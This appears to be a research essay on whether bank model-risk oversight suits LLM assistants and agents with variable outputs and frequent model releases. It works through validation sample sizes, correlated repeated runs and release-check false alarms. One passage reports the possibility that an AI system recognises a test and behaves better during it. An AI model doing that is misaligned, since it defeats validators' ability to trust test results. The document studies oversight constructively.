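# Does traditional risk and compliance oversight suit AI systems with variable outputs and frequent releases?

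## What traditional oversight expects of the systems it approves

Banks, medical regulators and product-safety authorities oversee technology in broadly the same way. An independent reviewer tests a defined version of a system, and someone with authority approves it. Rules determine which later changes need new testing, and reviewers periodically check whether the system still works. These methods were developed for credit-scoring formulas, infusion pumps and machinery. Many organisations now apply them to products that run on large language models, the kind of AI that answers in free text, but it is not obvious that the methods suit these products.

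Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about accounts and fees. The bank is the deployer, which means it builds the product and is responsible for its use. The underlying model comes from a provider, an AI developer that runs it on its own computers and lets the bank's software call it by name over the internet. In March the bank's validation team puts several hundred questions to the assistant, reads the answers and approves it. In April the provider changes the model. The bank's own code hasn't changed and its records still show an approved system, but customers are now using a model that nobody at the bank has tested. Whether the March approval is still valid depends on the assumptions behind it, and the rules for bank models are a good place to find them.

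### The cycle at a bank

Model risk management is how banks inventory, validate, monitor and govern their quantitative models. For fifteen years its main text in the United States was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number on its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). That letter told supervisors to take each bank's size and complexity into account. The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance.

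The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a "model" as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a credit scorecard, which uses income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default. The inputs could be expert judgement, but the output had to be a number, so an assistant that returns sentences did not meet the literal definition. A footnote nevertheless called for "a rigorous control process" over such qualitative tools too. The agencies saw risk mainly in models that are wrong and in sound models used for something they do not suit.

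The cycle starts with an inventory. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted each bank to keep a firm-wide list of its models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the date of its last update, the people responsible and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. A variant that warranted its own validation was to be listed separately.

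Validation, an independent check that the model is fit for its stated use, comes before first use. Validators should generally not build or use the model, or have a stake in the verdict. They read the documentation, question the assumptions and the data, and vary the inputs to see whether the outputs change as they should. They also compare predictions with what happened. For a scorecard, they take borrowers from a period that the developers did not use, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and check whether the difference is within the expected statistical range. Until any significant deficiencies are fixed, the bank keeps the model out of use or allows it only under very tight constraints.

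After approval, change control rules set out which changes need testing or a new approval, and who decides. Under SR 11-7, only approved staff may change the code, and the bank logs every change. A material change in structure or technique goes through validation before it takes effect. For adjustments to a model, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended testing the old and new versions side by side against real outcomes. If the new version does no better, it is probably not ready to replace the old one.

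Monitoring begins when the model goes live. Staff compare its outputs with those of an alternative model and track how often employees override it, since frequent overrides often mean the model needs rebuilding. The bank reviews each model at least once a year to see whether it works as intended and whether the existing checks are enough. The Federal Reserve and OCC also thought it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval.

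Banks commonly divide all this work among three lines of defence. SR 11-7 does not use the phrase, but the roles that the Federal Reserve and OCC described match it closely:

- The business unit that uses a model owns it and carries the risk. Its staff must see that the model has gone through validation, and must promptly identify new or changed models.
- An independent risk function manages validation, sets limits and has the authority to restrict a model's use.
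- Internal audit examines whether the whole arrangement works. Auditors check that the inventory is complete, that validations happen on time and that staff follow the procedures for updates.

The arrangement depends on the business unit to report changes. If the bank's product team never learns of the provider's April change, it can't report it, and the risk function has no reason to test again. The auditors may well find a complete file for a model that is no longer in use.

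### Medical devices and European product law

The pattern is much the same outside banking. In the United States, many medical devices of moderate risk reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, and the agency clears the device for a stated use. The maker must make a new submission for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use.

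In the European Union, a manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells a regulated product. It compiles technical documentation, shows that the product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. For many higher-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body must also examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. A substantially modified product generally needs a new assessment.

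### What the cycle needs in order to work

The regimes differ in who decides and on what evidence, but they share some expectations about the system under review. SR 11-7 does not list these expectations, but its steps make little sense without them.

1. An identifiable version. The system that the validators tested is the system that is running, and somebody at the bank would know if it were not. Both the inventory and the change log rest on this.
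2. A bounded use. The purpose and the range of inputs are narrow enough to write down, so validators can test across the range and at its edges.
3. Repeatable or measurable behaviour. The same input gives the same output, or the outputs vary within a spread that a validator can estimate. Under SR 11-7, a large swing in the output after a small change in the input was a possible sign of an unstable model.
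4. Change slower than review. A validation may take weeks or months, and its conclusions have to stay true for long enough afterwards to be worth having.
5. Access to the design. Validators can read how the model works, in enough detail for someone who has never seen it before to understand its operation and its limits.
6. Known correct answers to compare with. A borrower defaults or does not, and the bank eventually finds out which.

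Recent critics of model risk management focus on its assumption that a model has a stable version and changes slowly. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that each part of the framework presumes a model with "the same weights, the same input schema, the same output contract" until someone explicitly changes it. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Narayanan and Nagaraj write about agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, often over many steps. The provider of an agent's language model can update the model on its own schedule, so an agent that passed validation yesterday may run on different weights today even though nobody at the bank has changed anything.

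Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, similarly read SR 11-7 as assuming, largely implicitly, that a validated model gives stable and auditable outputs between reviews. They imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a vendor's language model. When the vendor upgrades the model, the fund's returns shift, but no alert goes off because no single component is broken.

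On this point both papers argue from constructed cases, and the 2011 text is less static than they make it sound. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe traditional validation as a point-in-time exercise. But the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that validation "should continue on an ongoing basis after a model goes into use", and the annual review was a minimum. They had also thought about several difficulties that people now raise about AI:

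- Where a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank may have to lean more on varying the inputs and on comparison with other models, and it should monitor the vendor's model against its own outcomes.
- Where data are too thin for the usual tests, the bank should record the gap, tell senior management and compensate with other controls.
- Where a vendor's model might disappear, the bank needs a contingency plan.

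The agencies expected vendors to update their products over time and to share their monitoring results with clients. But SR 11-7 has no specific procedure for a vendor's change that takes effect before the bank knows about it. Its rule that material changes must be validated first works only if the bank controls when they take effect.

Supervisors who wrote guidance for statistical models were already familiar with uncertainty. Whether a language model poses a different problem depends on how it produces an answer.

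### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one small piece at a time. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, usually draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. If z_i is the score of token i, the usual conversion is

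p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is a setting with the name "temperature". Suppose only three tokens are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the leader's share rises to about 87 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero the leader always wins and the randomness should vanish, although in practice the same request can still return different texts, partly because the provider's computers do not always do the arithmetic in the same order. Another setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tail: the software keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to p and draws only from those.

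Small chances of a different token add up over a long answer. If a model picks the most likely token 99 per cent of the time at each step, it will do so at every step of a 200-token answer only about 13 per cent of the time. Most differences are harmless, such as a synonym or a different opening phrase. But if an early token is "no" where it would usually be "yes", the rest of the answer will tend to justify the "no".

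These settings matter to a validator, and a developer can change their defaults. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, records an example in its public change log, *Claude Platform release notes*. On 22 May 2025, the company lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. Customers who had left the setting alone then got answers from a slightly different distribution under the same model name.

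Customers could at least set the old value again, but newer models don't allow this. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any temperature or top-p other than the default, and the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 drops both settings for every model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which also does not report its token probabilities. A validator of such a model cannot reduce the randomness of its sampling or see those probabilities, and so has to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

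### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call AI systems "probabilistic" may have any of three things in mind, and each calls for a different response.

Traditional oversight expects some statistical error. A credit scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, but some of the applicants it rates as safe will still default. Banks have long experience with this kind of error and use back-testing to measure it.

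Another is random output, or nondeterminism, which means the same input to the same version can produce different outputs. Some traditional models have it too. A pricing model may simulate thousands of random market paths, but an analyst can fix the random numbers in advance or run more paths until the noise is negligible. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that sampling noise around an estimate is bounded and well understood, whereas an agent samples at every step of its reasoning, so two runs of the same request may call different tools in a different order.

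Open-ended input also makes the bank's assistant hard to validate. A scorecard accepts a fixed set of fields, but customers can type anything into the assistant, in any language and with several questions mixed together. The validators' few hundred test questions can't cover everything customers ask, even if the assistant always answers the same question the same way.

The assistant has all three. By repeating questions, the bank can measure how much the output varies at random, but not how the assistant handles questions nobody thought to try. To measure statistical error, the bank needs correct answers, and no later event supplies them as a default does for a loan. Somebody has to write the answers or grade the replies, and keep both up to date as fees and policies change.

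### How fast the models change

Between the start of 2026 and 9 November, Anthropic released twelve models to all its customers and four more to restricted groups. The twelve came 25 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from six to 58 days. By early December, Anthropic had also retired eight older models.

| 2026 | Claude models released to all customers | Claude models retired |
|---|---|---|
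| January | none | Opus 3 (5th) |
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5 (19th) |
| March | none | none |
| April | Opus 4.7 (16th) | Haiku 3 (20th) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | none |
| June | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 (15th) |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | none |
| August | none | Opus 4.1 (5th) |
| September | Fable 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | none |
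| October | Haiku 5.5 (7th) | none |
| November | Fable 5.2 (9th) | Sonnet 4.5 (30th) |

Releasing a new model does not by itself change the older ones. A bank whose software specified Claude Opus 4.6 in March could keep using it after Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April. This was useful because Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 included changes that could break existing code.

Customers have to switch models when the one they use is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and after the retirement date every request to it fails. Opus 4.1 was available for exactly one year, and Sonnet 3.7 for five days short of a year. Anthropic has promised only that it will not retire Opus 4.6 before 5 February 2027, so a bank that validated the model in March 2026 could lose it before the first annual review is due. Customers can also lose access to a model that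 has not been retired. On 1 July Anthropic announced that it had restored access to Fable 5, which was then three weeks old.

OpenAI's pace was similar. Its changelog lists fourteen general-purpose text models on eight dates between 5 March and 26 October, excluding variants for chat, coding, security and biology. OpenAI normally promises more warning than Anthropic, with at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. Six months is probably enough time for a bank to validate a replacement. Specialised variants can still be short-lived. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, became available to outside developers on 14 January, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 23 July.

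The March approval is most exposed to silent updates, in which the provider changes a model or its serving system but keeps the name customers use to call it. Providers intend some names to point to newer models over time. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March and pointed the name to a newer model on 16 March. It updated the model behind a later name of this kind, chat-latest, in June, August and October. OpenAI recommends its main models over chat-latest for production use, so a careful bank would not have built on chat-latest.

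The main models also change, though less often. On 13 March, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image handling and told customers that no action was needed. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault that had degraded their image understanding and recommended that customers who rely on images rerun their evaluations. Both changes were improvements, and OpenAI announced both. But a bank that had just tested one of these models on scanned documents would have had results for a version that no longer existed, and would have learned of the change from a changelog entry.

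## What variable outputs and frequent releases do to a test result

For about thirty years, bank supervisors have judged models whose predictions are probabilities, and they have a set procedure for telling a bad model from bad luck. So variation in a language model's answers is, by itself, a weak argument against traditional oversight. The more important question is whether the conditions that make the supervisors' procedure work also hold when a bank tests an AI assistant.

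### How supervisors tell a bad model from bad luck

Every day, a bank that trades securities estimates how much it might lose by the next day. A common measure is value-at-risk at the 99% level, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, explained in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) how to check these estimates. The bank compares each estimate with the next day's profit or loss and counts an "exception" whenever the loss exceeds the estimate. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

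Actual counts scatter around that average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. An accurate model therefore has five or more exceptions in 10.8 per cent of years through bad luck alone. Now take a model whose estimates cover only 97 per cent of days. It averages 7.5 exceptions a year, yet in 12.8 per cent of years it has four or fewer. The difference between 97 and 99 per cent is not trivial. If trading results follow a normal distribution, an accurate estimate of the possible loss is nearly 25 per cent larger than the poor model's.

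A supervisor who rejected every model with five exceptions would fairly often reject accurate models and accept inaccurate ones, and moving the cut-off would reduce one mistake only by increasing the other. With a cut-off of seven, the supervisor would wrongly reject 1.4 per cent of accurate models but would accept the 97 per cent model 37.5 per cent of the time. The Committee therefore chose three zones, with stronger responses as the evidence against a model increases. The probabilities below follow from its current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which keeps the 1996 boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber.

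| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a 97% model | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 12.8% | None |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 65.1% | Questions, and usually a higher capital requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22.1% | Higher capital requirement, possible ban on the model |

The 1996 framework put the burden on a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model was sound. The Basel Committee admitted that the test had limited power to separate good models from bad ones, but preferred a clear, imperfect rule to judgement alone.

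Supervisors also have guidance for when failures are rare. *Credit risk* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, covers the validation of loan portfolios with very few defaults.

### What the backtest has and an assistant lacks

The backtest needs only one number a day from the model, which can be checked against the market result by the next day. The method behind the estimates stays much the same all year, so 250 days of results can be treated as a test of one method. The 1996 framework also assumes that each day's result is independent of the others.

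The bank's assistant from the previous section gives a paragraph instead of a number. A reply about overdraft fees might quote the right amount but get the date wrong and leave out an exemption. A grader has to decide whether that is a failure, and a stricter grader will find more failures in the same replies. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the same is true of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The reported failure rate depends on the model, how the tester questioned it and the scoring rule together. If the bank changes its grading guide between two versions of the assistant, it can't compare their scores.

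The missing outcome is a bigger problem. Under the Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach*, a day counts as an exception if the bank cannot compute its profit or loss. This rule sensibly stops banks from avoiding exceptions by losing data. Applied to the assistant, it would count nearly every conversation as a failure until somebody had read it.

Testing is still possible despite both difficulties. The bank can write a grading guide, draw a sample of questions and pay experts to mark each reply as acceptable or not. This gives it a pass or fail for each trial, much like the exceptions in a backtest. But the bank has to pay for each result, so the sample size matters a lot.

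### Three thousand clean answers

Suppose the bank wants to show that the assistant fails, meaning it gives a seriously wrong answer, on fewer than 1 question in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 5 per cent after 2,995 trials. So about 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n at the same confidence. Kaur traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

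If an expert needs five minutes to review each answer, the work grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 2,500 hours |

One person would need more than six working weeks to do 250 hours of work, while ten people could finish in three or four days. A large bank can manage that once, but strictly speaking it has to repeat the work for every new version, because the clean answers came from the old one. A dozen versions a year would take 3,000 hours.

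A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 questions fails a tenth as often as the bank allows, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. An assistant that fails once in 3,000 questions will usually fail the test. A bank that wants to tolerate one failure and still support the same limit must plan for about 4,740 trials from the start. The Basel Committee faced the same trade-off with its cut-offs.

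Kaur asks how much a clean result should change a tester's mind, which is more useful than a single pass mark. Suppose a model fails either at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and it gives clean answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, this result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, it multiplies them by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are good enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For the bank, a few hundred questions may well be enough to catch an assistant that often misquotes fees, but they give almost no evidence about whether it will occasionally reveal one customer's balance to another.

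Validators can look for rare failures more effectively by designing attacks than by asking more ordinary questions. Suppose they could design an attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a bad system and 10 per cent against an acceptable one. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The percentages are invented, and a real bank would need examples of bad and acceptable systems to measure them. Even so, the general point favours traditional validation, in which experts deliberately vary the inputs and probe the limits.

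Agents make the arithmetic harder because each task has many steps. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write the chance of at least one harmful action in a task as

1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance at each step and T is the number of steps. With a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step, an agent would do something harmful in 4.9 per cent of 50-step tasks. To get below 1 task in 1,000, the chance per step has to be under 1 in 50,000, and about 150,000 clean, independent steps are necessary to support that. The bank could test 3,000 whole tasks instead, but an expert will not review 50 steps in five minutes.

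The bank can save money by having another AI model grade the answers. Suppose this judge catches 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers. If all 3,000 answers are good, experts read only the 30 or so that it flags, which takes two and a half hours instead of 250. If they find no real failure, the result supports a failure rate below about 1 in 800, which is only slightly weaker than if they had read every answer. The time saved is well worth that difference, provided the 80 per cent figure is right. To measure that figure, the bank needs many real failures that experts have already identified, and a reasonably good assistant produces few of them.

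AI judges' verdicts also vary when the same question is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked them each question 50 times and found that taking a majority vote brought little further gain after about 20 trials. Repetition can cancel random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the most consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

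### Ten runs of the same question

The assistant's own answers have this problem too. Good test questions take time to write, so the bank might write 300 and run each ten times. The resulting 3,000 answers are not independent trials, because if the assistant misunderstands a question once, it will probably misunderstand it again. The Basel Committee noted in 1996 that a sudden shift in the markets could similarly cause many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason.

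Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question, the effective sample is the number of answers divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per question and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If none of them is a failure, they support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 180, rather than the 1 in 1,000 they would support if they were all independent. More runs would add little, because at this correlation repeating a question can never give the equivalent of more than two independent answers, or 600 for all 300 questions.

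The correlation may be higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. The median correlation between runs was 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of the problems. Treating the runs as independent would make confidence intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should be. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition could narrow a correct interval by only 14 per cent. With a correlation of 0.744, the bank's 3,000 answers would provide about as much information as 390 independent ones.

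These figures come from coding problems at a fairly low temperature, and many of the problems were either easy or hopeless for a given model. Questions about bank fees could behave differently. The formula is also only a guide when failures are very rare, because much depends on where they occur:

- If the assistant slips at random on any question, repeats are nearly as good as new questions, and 3,000 clean answers do support 1 in 1,000.
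- If it always fails on one question in 1,000 and never on the rest, ten runs of a question reveal no more than one run, and 300 clean questions support only 1 in 100.

A bank can't tell in advance which of these it has, and it can't estimate the correlation from single runs, which is a good reason to repeat some questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending most of the testing budget on new problems. They also point out that the value of repeats depends on what the tester wants to know. For a regression test, which checks whether a fixed set of cases still works, repeats do improve precision, and an interval that treats all the runs as independent is about twice as wide as it should be.

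### Questions outside the test

All these limits apply only to the mix of questions the bank tested. Suppose the 3,000 clean answers covered ordinary accounts. After launch, 5 per cent of customers ask about something the test left out, such as a deceased relative's account, and the assistant gets one in ten of these seriously wrong. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.10, or 5 in 1,000, which is five times the limit the bank thought it had established. The bank calculated the limit correctly, but another 30,000 trials of the original questions would not have revealed the problem.

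For this reason Kaur treats the match between test inputs and real inputs as a separate condition from sample size. The bank can get a larger sample by spending more, but it has to know its customers to make the sample representative. It can take questions from call-centre records before launch and from real conversations afterwards. It can also estimate the failure rate for each kind of question and recalculate the overall rate as the mix changes. These methods do not cover types of question that have not come up yet. Credit modellers face a milder version of this problem when a new kind of borrower applies.

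Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for inputs that the bank missed. Nagaraj and Lee contrast them with the economic conditions in a credit model, which may be harsh but are not designed to defeat it. Past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones if attackers change tactics in response to the controls. Nagaraj and Lee also raise the possibility that an AI system recognises a test and behaves better during it than in real use, a problem for which they see no equivalent in banking. A validator could then get a misleading result even with a perfectly representative set of questions.

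### A version that lasts ten weeks

Suppose validation takes eight weeks and each version of the bank's model lasts ten. If the bank waits for approval, it gets two weeks of use before it has to validate the next version. If it goes live immediately, customers use an unvalidated version for eight of the ten weeks. With a version that lasts a year, the same validation leaves 44 weeks of approved use, or about 85 per cent of the version's life.

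How long a version stays available therefore matters more than how often new ones appear. Anthropic releases a model about every 25 days, so a bank validating every release would have two or three eight-week validations running at any time. A bank that keeps one version fixed, where the provider allows it, avoids this problem until the provider retires the model. Ten weeks is a more realistic lifetime for the model behind a name that the provider reassigns to newer models, such as OpenAI's chat-latest.

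More staff can shorten part of the delay. Ten reviewers can read 3,000 answers in less than a week, and much of the documentation for one version will carry over to the next. Observation over time is harder to speed up. The Basel Committee requires a report on a full year of backtesting before a value-at-risk model is approved, but a version that lasts ten weeks provides only about 50 trading days of data.

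Under the Committee's rules for other sample sizes, the yellow zone for a 50-day backtest would begin at two exceptions. The model that covers only 97 per cent of days would stay in the green zone 56 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent over a full year. The test would still be valid, but a supervisor would learn little from a green result. The same applies to any part of an assistant's evaluation that depends on real use, such as complaints that take months to arrive.

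### Twenty-four release checks a year

Most organisations that change their software often don't repeat the full validation each time. They run a shorter check before each release and look further only if it raises an alarm. Suppose the check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the bank runs it 24 times a year. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

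1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

Even if a bank's assistant never gets worse, the bank can expect about one false alarm a year. If every alarm leads to an eight-week validation, staff will soon look for reasons to ignore alarms.

The bank could raise the threshold, but then it would miss more real problems. Say the check uses 300 independent cases and a healthy assistant fails 5 per cent of them, or 15 on average. With an alarm at 22 failures, the false-alarm rate is about 5 per cent per check, and a release whose true failure rate has risen to 8 per cent is caught about 70 per cent of the time. With an alarm at 28 failures, the chance of a false alarm over the year drops to about 3 per cent, but the check catches the bad release only 22 per cent of the time. More cases would improve both figures, and statistical methods can control the error over a long series of changes.

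Banks and their supervisors already tolerate false alarms. An accurate value-at-risk model has a 68 per cent chance of entering the yellow zone at least once in ten separate years. This is acceptable because the first response is a conversation and some extra capital rather than an immediate ban. A release check could work the same way, with a second sample or closer monitoring after a weak alarm and a halt after a strong one. Repeated false alarms are a problem mainly for organisations that treat every check as pass or fail.

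### Whether model risk management fails or adapts

Several recent papers argue that banks' model risk management can't handle these systems. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) says it struggles with the complexity, unpredictability and opacity of large generative models. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that it wrongly assumes validation can establish a stable distribution of outputs. They say an agent's path varies between runs, so one validation pass certifies only the paths the validators saw. Aldridge and Krawciw object specifically to value-at-risk, which they say suits systems with fixed decision rules. They argue that better estimation can't fix the mismatch when the rules keep changing.

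Nagaraj (2026) argues mathematically in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* that when several models adapt to a shared signal, each can stay within its own approved limit while the group drifts out of bounds. A bank that validates the models one at a time would not detect the drift. The result depends on how strongly the models influence one another and how they are connected.

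The same Nagaraj is also co-author of the clearest defence of the old approach. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve and write in a personal capacity, call the model risk life cycle "the right skeleton for agentic systems". They would keep most of its stages and change what happens in them:

| Stage | What stays | What changes for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A register of every system | Risk tiers depend on autonomy, reversibility and how far damage can spread |
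| Development | Standards before deployment | Limits on what the agent can do are part of the design |
| Validation | Independent experts with the power to block use | They look for cheap, effective attacks and for systems that behave differently under test |
| Monitoring | Comparison of results with earlier assumptions | A new version of the underlying model triggers revalidation |
| Capital | Very little | Human review, restricted permissions and ways to undo actions replace the financial buffer |
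| Three lines of defence | The whole arrangement | Records also cover prompts, tools and data sources |

Capital is the only stage that Nagaraj and Lee would replace outright. A bank can hold money against a trading loss because money can cover the loss, but money can't recover customers' private data once it has been released. They prove that for such irreversible harms, prevention is the only control that works if human review can't stop the action in time. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this condition, and that review still gives some protection where a reviewer can stop some of the actions. They also chose their numerical values for illustration, and they describe estimating real ones as the central unsolved problem. Their paper is a reasoned design for an adapted life cycle, but no bank's experience yet shows that it works.

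*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) takes a similar approach. It divides an agent's work into beliefs, forecasts, actions and results, and validates each separately, because an agent with bad beliefs can still make money for a while. Dixon applies the method to an agent that manages an investment portfolio and estimates the state of the economy. The agent kept assigning a high probability to a crisis while markets were fairly calm, and a check of overall returns alone could have missed that. The method relies on market outcomes, so it suits a trading agent much better than an assistant that answers questions.

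The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Narayanan and Nagaraj want to replace the periodic inventory, but their replacement still finds and registers each agent, validates it before use and monitors it afterwards. The main difference is that software automatically updates the records and blocks agents, which banks have traditionally relied on people to do. This makes oversight much faster but changes its principles only slightly.

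A random sample supports conclusions about cases outside it, provided that they come from the same population, so the critics are wrong that a validation pass is evidence only about the paths it sampled. Three thousand clean, independent tasks put an upper limit on the likely failure rate, even for an agent that never takes the same path twice. The critics' argument holds when real inputs differ from the tested ones, but that can also happen with a perfectly repeatable model.

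Aldridge and Krawciw's point about value-at-risk has a similar weakness. The measure has never depended on fixed decision rules, since human traders change their minds all day. It estimates how a move in prices would affect the positions held at the end of the day. The Basel Committee says it cannot capture losses from trades made during the following day. That gap existed before AI agents, though an agent that trades quickly could make it more important.

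Their survey evidence also doesn't show that the traditional framework fails when a firm applies it. In an informal LinkedIn poll, 88 per cent of finance professionals said they had no working governance framework for agentic AI. Among 75 large money managers that disclosed some use of AI in regulatory filings, 24 disclosed a formal policy for it. Even if the self-selected poll is representative, it suggests only that many firms have not applied any framework.

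The most doubtful premise is that deployed models learn continuously. Many deployed language models don't learn from their conversations. Their weights stay the same until the provider installs new ones, although the documents, prompts and tools around them may change in the meantime. Aldridge and Krawciw base their case on systems that firms retrain continuously or at intervals, and Nagaraj assumes models that update their own parameters in response to market data. Such systems exist, and a validated version of one may be out of date within weeks or may never exist. Nagaraj concedes, however, that the mathematics does not describe the raw weights of a large generative model, and the paper's simulations do not use a trained network.

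Whether a model changes gradually or in steps affects whether the bank should replace the old methods or adapt them. Change control needs a definite change to review, so if a model changed a little every hour, the bank would have to rely on limits and constant measurement. If the model changes in steps, the bank can test it before and after each one, as SR 11-7 already recommended for adjustments to a model. The bank then mostly needs to know when a step has happened. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have software regularly check with the provider which version is running, and Nagaraj and Lee would treat any new version as a reason to revalidate. Both ideas work when the provider labels the change, but neither would catch an update made without a new version label.

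## Experiments that repeat the same question and compare versions

A bank that suspects an unlabelled update to its AI assistant can ask it the same questions in March and again in May. Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the bank also needs to measure how often a single version gives different answers to the same question. The comparison is evidence of a change only if answers differ more often between the two dates than within one version. Researchers have measured both rates, though rarely in the same study.

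### How much one version disagrees with itself

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent identical prompts to two small models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b. OpenAI served the first, and Nicholson ran the second on a single chip. Nicholson sent each model one set of 100 prompts 30 times and another set of 25 prompts 20 times. The prompts ranged from loose requests, such as summarising a well-known novel, to translations with strict formatting rules.

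The study divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. It also measured the word overlap between two answers, which is the number of words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Temperature | Prompt | Distinct answers as a share of runs | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | Identical | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | Reworded | 0.57 | 0.63 |
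| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | Identical | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | Identical | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | Reworded | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | Identical | 0.99 | 0.47 |

A share of 0.24 means about seven distinct answers in 30 runs. It doesn't support Nicholson's reading that the output differs roughly a quarter of the time, because that rate also depends on how common each answer is. Two runs picked at random would differ 37 per cent of the time if one answer appeared 24 times and six others once each, and 89 per cent of the time if the seven answers were about equally common.

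Both measures also depend on wording, so a harmless synonym counts as a difference, as Nicholson acknowledges. For the bank, the rows for reworded prompts are probably the most useful, because customers phrase the same question about overdraft fees differently, and small changes in phrasing more than doubled the number of distinct answers at temperature 0.

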